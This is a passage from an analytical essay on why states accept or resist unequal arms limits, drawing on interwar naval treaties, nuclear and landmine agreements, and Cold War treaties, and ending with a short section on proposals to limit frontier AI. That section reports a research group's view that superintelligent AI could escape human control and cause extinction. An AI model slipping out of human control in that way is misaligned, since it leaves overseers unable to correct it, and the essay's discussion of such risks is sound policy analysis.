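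The Naval General Staff, which planned for war, was furious all the same. Kato Tomosaburo, whom Asada regards as the navy's last effective leader, had died in 1923. After his death the General Staff pushed for a large fleet, while Navy Ministry officials mostly wanted to keep the treaties. In 1930 Kato Hiroharu, the chief of the General Staff, accused the cabinet of infringing the emperor's command of the armed forces by overruling the navy. The cabinet ratified the treaty anyway. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the next year. Army officers seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's approval, and in 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai. Osumi Mineo, the navy minister, then forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the treaties.

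### Equal ships or equal security?

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish, or at least limit as strictly as possible, "aggressive war vessels". Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a single total that no navy could exceed. Its delegates wanted this total to be low enough that Japan would have to scrap ships too. With a limit of 250,000 tons of capital ships, for example, Japan would have scrapped 65,000 tons and the United States and Britain 275,000 each.

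The US secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* that nations were entitled to equal security, which did not mean equal armaments. Norman Davis led the American delegation at the London naval conference that opened in December 1935. In January 1936 he argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that distance, coastlines, fortifications and overseas possessions mattered as much as ships, so equal security required unequal navies. To take invented figures, if only 60% of the American fleet could fight in the western Pacific, equal tonnage would give Japan a local advantage of five to three.

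Saito had a fair answer to this. In a Philadelphia speech in November 1934, he pointed out that the American argument always imagined the American navy fighting in the western Pacific and never the Japanese navy fighting in the eastern Pacific. *No Ratios*, a press report of the speech on Papers Past, also reports him saying that the ratio involved "the question of prestige" and that people looked down on Japan as a spoiled child. He thought the Americans and British were really afraid of what an equal Japan might do in China, not for their own safety. He was probably right, and they had some reason to be afraid, since Japan had just seized Manchuria.

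In private, Japan's foreign minister, Hirota Koki, suggested that Japan wanted the right to naval equality more than the ships. He told an American diplomat in September 1934 that Japan had no intention whatever of building a navy equal to Britain's or America's, according to *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. British negotiators tried to offer Japan that right without an equal fleet. According to an American admiral's account in The World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks*, they proposed a preamble recognising every treaty power's right to naval equality, along with building programmes that would roughly preserve the existing ratios. Under a tentative schedule for 1937 to 1942, Britain would have built six capital ships and Japan two. Japan's delegates, who included Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, took the figures home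 but would not accept responsibility for them, and the proposal was never adopted.

Hirota did not speak for the navy. In October 1934, a month after he gave this assurance, the Naval General Staff asked its designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns, though the treaty allowed no more than 16. This led to the *Yamato*, which Japan built in great secrecy. It was the most powerful battleship in the world when it joined the fleet.

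In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, described the pressure on Japan's civilian leaders. He reported rumours that young officers were plotting to assassinate members of the government, and wrote that some Japanese diplomats talked tough to protect their careers. Naval officials and newspapers insisted that Japan needed at least parity to defend its coast, though the same newspapers boasted that its navy could easily beat the American one. Grew also noted that the army and navy already took 47% of the budget, and predicted that Japan would never start a naval race it could not afford.

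By January 1936 Japan's Foreign Ministry wanted to stay in London and keep arguing for the common upper limit, while the navy wanted to break off the talks quickly, according to a Japanese newspaper cited in the Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936). The delegation walked out on 15 January. Six weeks later, rebel soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had said he would resist higher naval spending even without a treaty.

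When Britain suggested later that year that the freeze on Pacific fortifications be kept as a separate agreement, American officials decided against it. Pell records Davis's view that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for political stability, which it had not received. The record of the meeting also shows that the United States had lost little by this concession, since the army thought the Philippines indefensible and the navy's chief said there was no point in fortifying them now.

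Grew's prediction was wrong. Japan did race, and the United States outbuilt it once Congress voted the money. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had about 70% of the American tonnage, the ratio it had wanted since 1907, but its planners expected this to fall to about 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. On 1 November 1941 the navy minister, Shimada Shigetaro, said that the navy had a very good chance in the early fighting "with the present power ratio", according to ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*. He was less sure about a war that lasted into a third year. Japan's situation was close to the one in Fearon's account of preventive war. If a treaty had still held both navies to 5:3, Japan would have had 60% of the American tonnage, twice the share its planners expected for 1944.

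Dodge argues that the interwar agreements did almost nothing to improve relations with expansionist powers. That is fair for the 1930s but too harsh for the 1920s, when Japanese cabinets saved money under the Washington treaty. Takahashi, prime minister when Japan signed it, had also wanted restraint in China. The treaty did not create those policies, though, and it couldn't protect the politicians who believed in them.

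### Germany's claim to equal rights

Germany was complaining of unequal limits when the League of Nations' disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. The Treaty of Versailles allowed it 100,000 soldiers and 15,000 sailors, with no tanks, military aircraft or submarines, while its neighbours had no such limits. According to the treaty, German disarmament would make a general limitation of armaments possible. Germans concluded that the other powers must either come down to Germany's level or let Germany come up to theirs. A declaration by the German universities, quoted in Papers Past's *Disarmament Plea*, said that one-sided disarmament violated "the principles of equal rights and equal security".

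Germany walked out of the World Disarmament Conference in July 1932. In a memorandum that August, it asked the other powers to accept the principle of equality but left the question of which weapons it would have for later. This worried France, because Germany had about 65 million people to France's 42 million and a larger industry, so equal rights would in time mean a stronger German army. France wanted inspections and a security system first, and equality in stages afterwards.

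On 11 December 1932, Britain, France, Italy and the United States agreed with Germany on a formula that granted it equality of rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". The formula let France emphasize security and Germany emphasize equality. The Hawera Star's *Condition by Germany* (1933) reported on 28 January that Germany's chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, had announced Germany's return to the disarmament conference but insisted that it would never sign anything that distinguished between the rights of victors and vanquished. Hitler replaced Schleicher as chancellor on 30 January.

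By the autumn of 1933 Germany and the other powers were closer to agreement. Germany would accept supervision of its armaments if the same rules applied to everyone, according to a dispatch in Papers Past, but the two sides still disagreed about what equal rights meant in practice. On 14 October Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, proposed that Germany wait several years before the others disarmed to a common standard. Germany left the conference and the League that day.

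The complaint was partly sincere, and most German parties shared it, but the government's plans went well beyond equality. The German army had been secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union since the 1920s, and had plans for a much larger force before Hitler took office. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Hitler told senior officers that he wanted to conquer living space in the east. According to one general's notes, he said Germany would be in most danger while it was rearming, because if France had real statesmen it would attack before Germany was ready. Talking about equality in Geneva helped Germany through that period. Dodge criticizes the democracies for arguing over Germany's treaty compliance when they should have asked what its weapons were for, and that criticism is justified for the years after 1933.

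In March 1935 Hitler reintroduced conscription. Three months later he signed a naval agreement that limited Germany to 35% of Britain's tonnage, a worse ratio than the one Japan had just renounced. He accepted the inequality because the agreement let Germany build far more ships than Versailles did, and because Britain had approved it without consulting France. Germany renounced the agreement in 1939.

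### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to control nuclear weapons to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. It could inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile, which held about nine bombs in mid-1946.

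The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. All states would sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, and destroy their stocks within three months of it taking effect. They would discuss how to check compliance afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Each plan required the other side to take the first serious risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had collapsed, American planners would have known which sites to bomb. Even if it had succeeded, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have been barred from learning. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its only nuclear weapons in exchange for an unverifiable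 promise from a country with a much larger army in Europe.

Stalin did not want to remain without a bomb. He had put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. President Truman did not want to take risks either. In July 1946 he told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. The Commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the United States had about 170.

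Stalin seems very unlikely to have accepted any plan that left the Soviet Union unable to build its own bombs, and wounded pride had little to do with this refusal. A more generous American offer might have tested his motives better, for instance by putting some American bombs under international guard before the inspectors arrived in Russia.

### India and "nuclear apartheid"

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which had beaten India in a border war in 1962, qualified because it had tested its first device a little over two years before that date. India did not qualify, and it refused to sign the treaty in 1968. Its diplomats objected that the nuclear powers' promise to disarm was vague while everyone else's duties were firm.

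The best-known statement of India's case is Jaswant Singh's essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, a few months after India tested five nuclear devices. Singh was a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. He argued that the West evidently believes deterrence works for it, and that nobody has explained why it should fail in India. Most powerful states either had nuclear weapons or were protected by an ally's, while India lay between two nuclear-armed neighbours with no such protection. Singh also complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had extended it indefinitely in 1995, making permanent a division between nuclear and non-nuclear states that might have been temporary. He proposed that either every state should disarm or the existing nuclear powers should accept that India had the same right to security as they did.

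Much of this argument is about China and Pakistan, although the word "apartheid" makes it sound like one about dignity. Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton on the day of the first tests also cited China's 1962 war with India and its help to Pakistan. There is good evidence that the security worry was real. In 1967, while governments were still drafting the treaty, India sent envoys to Moscow, Washington and London to seek a guarantee against nuclear attack, but received none that it found credible.

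The timing of India's tests fits the security explanation less well. China tested its bomb in 1964. India tested a single device in 1974, called it peaceful, then waited 24 years to test again. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that a government driven mainly by fear of China would have started a crash programme in the 1960s, and that Indira Gandhi's domestic troubles helped explain the 1974 test. Domestic politics also mattered in 1998, when Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, which had promised nuclear weapons in its manifesto, ordered the tests within weeks of forming a shaky coalition. But his predecessor from the rival Congress party, Narasimha Rao, had prepared to test in 1995 and drew back when American satellites spotted the work. The party in power had more effect on the timing of India's tests than on its desire to test.

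The United States and other countries imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests but soon lifted most of them. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy reactors and fuel, although it had not joined the NPT. India placed some of its civilian reactors under international inspection in return, but kept its weapons. By staying outside the treaty, India in practice received much of what Singh had asked for.

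### Pakistan and the stocks that a cut-off would ignore

Pakistan objects to a proposed treaty that would ban making more plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons. Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva have discussed this fissile material cut-off since the 1990s. In 2009 the conference agreed on a programme that included negotiations, but it works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the negotiations ever since.

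Pakistan objects that a ban on producing fissile material for weapons would let every state keep what it had already made. India has more plutonium than Pakistan if all its unsafeguarded material is counted, so a ban would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. Pakistani diplomats want a treaty that also reduces existing stocks. They say India's 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules worsened the disadvantage, because India can now run civilian reactors on imported uranium and save its own for weapons.

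The size of the gap between India and Pakistan depends on what one counts, as it does with a freeze on warheads. Much of India's plutonium is reactor-grade, which is usable in bombs but less convenient, and India says it needs the material for a future generation of power reactors. But SIPRI estimates that at the start of 2025 India had about 180 finished warheads and Pakistan about 170. Pakistan worries about what India could build later, and about India's much larger conventional forces.

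Delay has also been useful to Pakistan, which brought three more plutonium production reactors into operation between about 2010 and 2015 while the talks were stuck. A state that expects to catch up gains from every year without a freeze, so its objection can be both sincere and convenient. An offer to include existing stocks would test whether Pakistan's objection is sincere, but India and most of the recognised nuclear powers oppose including them, and Pakistan has never had to say how deep a cut in its own stock it would accept.

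### Finland, Poland and the Baltic states leave the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines on the same terms for all its members, but Russia never joined. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention in March 2025, and Finland announced two weeks later that it also planned to leave. All five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

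The four ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their armed forces needed freedom of choice. They had watched Russia use mines in huge numbers in Ukraine, where thick minefields helped stop the 2023 Ukrainian counter-offensive. Finland has a land border of about 1,340 km with Russia and a small population to guard it. Finnish leaders said they saw no immediate threat of attack and promised to use mines responsibly.

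The convention's exit clause, meant to stop states from abandoning the ban when it mattered most, gave countries next to Russia a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is at war by then, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that waited for a clear sign of invasion might therefore be too late to withdraw before the war.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines objected strongly. Civilians make up more than four-fifths of recorded mine casualties where their status is known, and many are killed or injured years after the fighting has ended. Critics also doubt that the mines add much to modern defences, since anti-vehicle mines, artillery and drones remain legal. Their broadest complaint is that if states keep humanitarian rules only until they feel threatened, the rules will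 protect nobody in war.

Norway also borders Russia, belongs to NATO and sees the same intelligence, yet it stayed in the Ottawa Convention on landmines and publicly regretted Finland's decision to leave. Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, so the two countries' military needs differ. Still, the comparison shows that states facing the same threat can respond differently. The Finnish parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18, which suggests broad agreement there about the danger. It is hard to see what prestige any of the five departing governments could have gained, and they left despite expecting criticism from friendly states.

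### Security, status or politics at home?

Governments' responses to offers that satisfied only one of these motives can help tell the motives apart. If Japan had cared mainly about status in 1934, the British preamble should have been attractive, because it recognised equality in principle without preventing Japan from building anything it said it planned to build. Germany received written recognition of the principle of equality in December 1932 but left the disarmament conference ten months later. By contrast, the freeze on Pacific fortifications eased a military problem without making the ratio look more equal, and Japan accepted the ratio for more than a decade.

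That favours security as an explanation, but states differ in what they want to secure. Japan's home waters were no more exposed in 1934 than in 1922, but by 1934 Japan held Manchuria and its officers wanted more of China, so they needed a fleet strong enough to keep the United States from interfering. By then "security" included the safety of conquests that other countries had good reason to resist. The same was true of Hitler's Germany. Finland and the Baltic states, by contrast, want mines to defend territory that is already theirs. A rival can therefore learn little from a refusal on grounds of security until it knows what the state is trying to secure.

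Domestic politics best explains the timing. Kato Tomosaburo accepted the 60% limit when he had the authority to silence his officers. His successors faced the same limit after assassins had killed the politicians who might have defended a treaty. In India, too, the grievance was decades old before a government acted on it.

Status is the hardest motive to assess because governments also use it to win support. Grew thought that Japan's leaders had stirred up the demand for parity themselves and had "burned her bridges", though he believed they could still persuade the public to change its mind. He underestimated how dangerous it had become for them to try. A minister who tells the public for years that a ratio is a national insult may be unable to sign one later, even if he never cared about the insult himself.

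Asada's history suggests that Hughes might have won considerable goodwill in the Japanese navy by conceding one and a half battleships in 1921, since Japan's failure to get a 70% ratio turned much of its navy against the treaties. The concession would also have given the Navy Ministry a better argument in 1930, when the dispute was still about ships. By 1934 the dispute was about China, and no naval ratio Washington could have offered would have settled it.

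## When have states accepted unequal limits?

In May 1972 the United States signed an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep almost 650 more nuclear missile launchers than the United States could have. The United States had not lost a war, and nobody was threatening it with sanctions. President Nixon accepted the smaller number because the agreement did not limit the weapons in which the United States was ahead. Other governments have accepted unequal limits because they had more weapons than they could afford, or because an ally had promised to defend them.

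### More launchers for one side, more warheads for the other

The Interim Agreement of 1972 came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and ran for five years. Each side could keep the land-based intercontinental missile launchers it had or was already building, but could add launchers on submarines only by scrapping older launchers. The ceilings below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The bomber numbers come from *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the Moscow summit by the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

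| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers (no limit) | about 450 | about 190 |

Because new submarine launchers had to replace old ones, the totals would stay close to 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet lead of 38%. Including bombers cuts that lead to 18%, and the United States led in warheads. The agreement did not stop the United States from fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. This programme would increase the warheads on its Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without new silos.

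Kissinger's office advised officials to compare the agreement with no agreement rather than with an ideal one. Without it, the Soviet Union, which was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and could not deploy a new submarine before 1978, so it gave up nothing it was going to build. These arguments were meant to sell the agreement, though, and Kissinger's staff conceded that the Soviet Union might not have planned to add land-based missiles anyway.

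Moscow also got talks on missile defences in return. It had wanted to discuss only those, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. They broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing to address both, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the thaw in relations with Moscow, thought the American lead in warheads would not last. He complained that the agreement left the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in payload, the weight its missiles could carry, and that the Soviet Union could use its larger payload to carry more warheads. Kissinger called the complaint absurd in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He argued that the Soviet payload advantage would have grown faster without an agreement and that no American programme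 could have changed it within five years.

Kissinger was right about the next five years, but after that events bore out Jackson's view. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several independently targeted warheads in the mid-1970s. Three warheads on each of its 1,618 land-based launchers would have totaled 4,854, more than twice the number on the US Minuteman force.

Jackson proposed an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to intercontinental forces "inferior" to those allowed to the Soviet Union. He did not try to defeat the agreement itself, which only two senators opposed. The Senate passed the amendment in September 1972 by 56 votes to 35. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) pointed out that the Nixon administration, which had just defended unequal numbers, supported the amendment in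 order to placate critics of the agreement.

The amendment did not define equality. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) collects Jackson's explanations, which shifted during the debate. On 3 August he wanted equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. By 11 August he wanted the count to allow for payload, and by 7 September he was including bombers.

In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok to limit each country to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Kissinger had been willing to keep trading a lead in one kind of weapon for a lead in another. The OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's official historian, describes a meeting at which he asked about offering Moscow an "edge" in launchers in return for an American lead in missiles with multiple warheads. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger dismissed the idea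 because extra warheads were of little use on missiles that lacked accuracy and payload. It would have been hard to convince the Senate that a lead in warheads made up for having fewer launchers when two members of the same government could not agree on what that lead was worth.

### Coming down to the same level

Under the INF Treaty, both sides reduced the missiles it covered to zero. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf 2020) puts the Soviet figure at about 1,750. Hundreds of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, so the gap in warheads was even larger.

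The Soviet Union had turned down much the same bargain when President Reagan proposed it in 1981. The United States had not yet put its new missiles in Europe, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap existing missiles in exchange for the United States cancelling a planned deployment. The American deployment began in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and by mid-1987 he had offered to ban the whole class of missiles.

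The Soviet Union was ahead in these missiles but had more to fear from them. Lippert (2025) points out in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that American missiles in Europe could strike Moscow, while Soviet missiles of the same range could not reach Washington. The Soviet Union also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so it could still retaliate without the missiles it gave up.

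The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) also set equal limits for both sides. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could each keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals, and equal numbers of combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact started with more and had to remove far more. In earlier talks Moscow had insisted on equal reductions, which would have increased its proportional lead, just as a cut of 500 warheads each would increase America's over China.

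The Soviet Union conceded less than the treaty's limits suggest. Gorbachev had announced large cuts in December 1988 without waiting for a treaty, and by 1990 the Warsaw Pact was collapsing. Before signing, the Soviet Union also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

### Who gives up a lead?

Treaties like these two are unusual. Lippert's study, from Leiden University, covers 29 European agreements between 1919 and 2015 that limited conventional forces, including the INF Treaty because it also banned missiles with conventional warheads. The stronger side kept its relative advantage in 22 of them and reduced it in the other seven, accepting parity in three of those. No agreement made the stronger side the weaker one. A weak state that signs can therefore usually expect the agreement to put the existing balance in writing.

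Lippert predicted that a stronger state would make concessions when it was short of money and saw either the wider world as stable or the existing balance as dangerous. All three conditions were present in four cases, and the stronger side made concessions in each. These were the INF treaty; the CFE treaty; the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Britain accepted parity with the United States; and the 1998 Belfast agreement, under which Britain reduced its forces in Northern Ireland.

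Six of the 29 agreements contradicted the predictions. In 1935, for example, Britain faced no severe shortage of money but still let Germany expand its navy from 14 to 35 tons of warships for every 100 British tons. In the peace treaties after the First World War, the winners conceded nothing even though they were short of money.

Lippert treats money as the most important factor, but a count of the study's own codings suggests that fear of the existing military balance mattered at least as much.

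| Stronger side's situation | Gave ground when this was true | Gave ground when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Short of money | 5 of 9 | 2 of 20 |
| Saw the existing balance as dangerous | 5 of 5 | 2 of 24 |
| Expected a stable wider order | 4 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

A state that is ahead may decide that its lead is making it less safe, for instance because a rival is racing to catch up or has put missiles within range of its capital. That would explain the second row. But the numbers are small, and the codings rest on Lippert's judgement of what leaders believed, which is hard to separate from what they later signed. The study also leaves out failed negotiations, so it can't show how often frightened or indebted states refused to give anything up.

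### Protection for states without the bomb

Most members of the NPT accepted a permanent disadvantage without receiving anything equal in return. Some of them could have built nuclear weapons. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought in the 1960s that West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel might all do so before long. China, India, Israel and South Africa did, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. None of those four had a defense treaty with the United States. West Germany, Japan and Australia had one, and none of them built a bomb. But neutral Sweden didn't build one either, and France did while it was an American ally, so an alliance was neither necessary nor always enough to keep a state from building the bomb.

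West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer worried that renouncing nuclear weapons would be the first step towards a neutral Germany on the superpowers' terms. The Soviet Union feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany would try to undo Germany's division, and US Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the Soviets might treat a West German bomb as grounds for war.

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding alongside the 1963 test ban. West Germany would have less reason to want a bomb if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone, and building one would endanger the city. The United States also promised to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently. A West German bomb would have put that protection at risk, so the promise also put pressure on West Germany not to build one.

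The superpowers still disagreed about NATO's nuclear arrangements. Washington quietly dropped its plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with multinational crews. In return, Moscow accepted a permanent West German seat on NATO's nuclear planning committee. It also stopped demanding that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ban NATO's existing training of allied crews to deliver American weapons in wartime. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975.

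The treaty's written promises were weaker. The nuclear powers agreed to *pursue* disarmament measures, but not to conclude any. They also offered help with civil nuclear power, but countries outside the treaty could get it too, and the United States was reluctant to cut off important ones such as Brazil. Cameron, drawing on work by Matthew Harries, concludes that enough non-nuclear states valued the security of a treaty that bound their neighbours more than they valued disarmament. The disarmament clause helped their governments present membership as more than accepting second-class status.

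Argentina and Brazil show how much a neighbour's restraint can matter. Both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years, while each ran a nuclear programme that worried the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998. India, with a nuclear-armed China next door and no ally to protect it, had much less to gain by joining.

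### Signing for different reasons

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, which they reduced to one in 1974. But not everyone in Washington wanted equal limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how rival groups of American officials came to support the treaty for opposite reasons.

In 1969 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with a dozen sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce much better defences than the Soviet Union could build. Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought that missile defences would upset the balance with Moscow whichever side had them, and wanted a ban.

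Then, in August 1969, Safeguard's first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 sites any time soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the few sites the United States could get for now. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each country or none at all, and Moscow immediately accepted low limits in principle.

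The Pentagon soon regretted the offer. When Congress seemed willing to fund more sites, Laird and Packard wanted the United States to have four sites for every Soviet one, and American negotiators later asked for two to one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that Nixon eventually decided Moscow would accept only equality. Officials who hoped for an American advantage still won the right to research new kinds of defence and a clause that let either country withdraw. They saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until the technology and the politics at home had improved.

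The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and began testing and deploying new defences, much as some in Washington had hoped. Russia then faced the American defences that the treaty had been meant to prevent. This doesn't prove that their plan worked, because the Soviet Union had collapsed by then and the main American argument for new defences was the threat from smaller states such as North Korea. Still, a government offered an equal limit has good reason to ask how long the other side expects to want it.

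### Does an arms build-up bring a rival to the table?

Many American officials believe that a rival will accept limits only once it sees that it will lose an arms race. Billingslea put this bluntly in 2020 when he boasted about spending an adversary "into oblivion". The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Under the gun* similarly argues that Russia will not take arms control seriously while it has a military advantage on its western flank, and that the West therefore needs to rearm.

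Woolf disputes this reading of history in an article for the Arms Control Association. She argues that supporters usually start from a successful treaty and look back for the spending that came before it, without asking what else changed. Safeguard is a poor example of strength, because Soviet leaders could see that the Senate had nearly stopped it, and they may have doubted that missile defence would work. Kissinger's office admitted that much of the congressional support for expanding Safeguard depended on its use as a bargaining chip.

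Woolf's argument about timing is strongest for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). American defence spending rose by 34%, from $317 billion in 1981 to $426 billion in 1986, but the talks made no progress during those years. The talks took nine years, and negotiators spent part of the last few working out how to count the new American weapons.

The INF Treaty is harder to explain without the American missile build-up. Woolf points out that the Soviets first responded to the new missiles by leaving the talks, and attributes much of the later agreement to Gorbachev's wish to reform the Soviet Union and reduce its military burden. That is persuasive, but Woolf also says NATO governments thought Moscow was unlikely to give up its SS-20s unless it faced a similar threat. Without the American missiles, Gorbachev could still have cut the SS-20s, but he would have had much less to ask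 for in return.

Woolf sees the START II treaty, signed in January 1993, as the only case in which the United States clearly bargained from strength. Russia could not afford to maintain its Soviet-era forces and agreed, after less than a year of talks, to give up all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the core of its arsenal. Russian officials soon had second thoughts, and NATO's expansion and its 1999 war over Kosovo reminded them how weak Russia had become. Russia abandoned the treaty, which had never taken effect, when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It kept its heavy missiles and began developing a replacement for them.

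The Interim Agreement may be better evidence for the build-up argument than any case Woolf discusses, but the build-up that mattered was Soviet. In 1972 the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, the United States was not, and Congress was unwilling to pay for more. That helped persuade Washington to accept fewer launchers. Even then, the United States signed partly because the limit interrupted the Soviet build-up. If Moscow had refused to stop, its new missiles would have given Washington a reason to build more of its own.

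### How long the bargains lasted

| Agreement | What was unequal | What made it acceptable | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement | More launchers for the Soviet Union | American lead in warheads and bombers | Five years from 1972, then informally |
| ABM Treaty | Nothing on paper | Different hopes for the future | 1972–2002 |
| INF Treaty | More Soviet missiles to destroy | Removal of a threat to Moscow, lower costs | 1988–2019 |
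| CFE Treaty | More Warsaw Pact weapons to remove | Lower costs, less risk of surprise attack | In force from 1992; Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| NPT | Five states keep nuclear weapons | Allies' protection, neighbours' restraint | Since 1970 |
| START II | Russia gives up the core of its land-based force | Little money to maintain it | Never in force |

In the deals that took effect, the side that gave up more could still deter an attack in some other way, or had an ally that could. It also expected to be worse off without an agreement. The parties could check compliance by satellite or limited inspections without exposing too much else. Under START II, which never took effect, Russia could still have retaliated, but American missile defences made it less certain that its smaller force would be enough.

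An arms treaty is at risk when the conditions that made it acceptable disappear. The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. As its former members joined NATO, equal ceilings for the two blocs made less and less sense to Moscow. In 1999 the parties agreed to replace them with national ceilings, but NATO governments refused to ratify the change until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years before the United States left, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. By then some American officials also wanted missiles of the range the treaty banned to use against China, which had never been bound by it.

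Cheating does not always end an agreement or prevent the next one. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty and START while the Soviet Union was still violating earlier agreements, and that Moscow dealt with those violations only in 1989. The equal limits of SALT II, the 1979 treaty based on the Vladivostok deal, held for years although the Senate never ratified the treaty. The United States deliberately exceeded the limits in late 1986. A year later, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that senators who wanted to restore them acknowledged other Soviet violations but said there was no evidence that Moscow had broken the limits on missile launchers.

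The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe’s Security Architecture After the Russo-Ukraine War* counts about half of the roughly 30 European agreements on conventional forces since the First World War as at least somewhat successful. An agreement can also succeed without lasting long. Kissinger's office expected new American submarines, bombers and missile defences to be ready, or nearly so, when the Interim Agreement expired. The United States could therefore accept fewer launchers for five years without accepting them permanently.

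## Why do governments resist limits on frontier AI?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a cap on how capable AI systems may become, so the most detailed proposals come from two American research groups. Both groups fear that people will lose control of very advanced AI, whichever country builds it. Their plans are specific enough to show what each government would give up and why both might refuse.

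### A ban and a slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would plausibly cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, but it would have to apply to every country.

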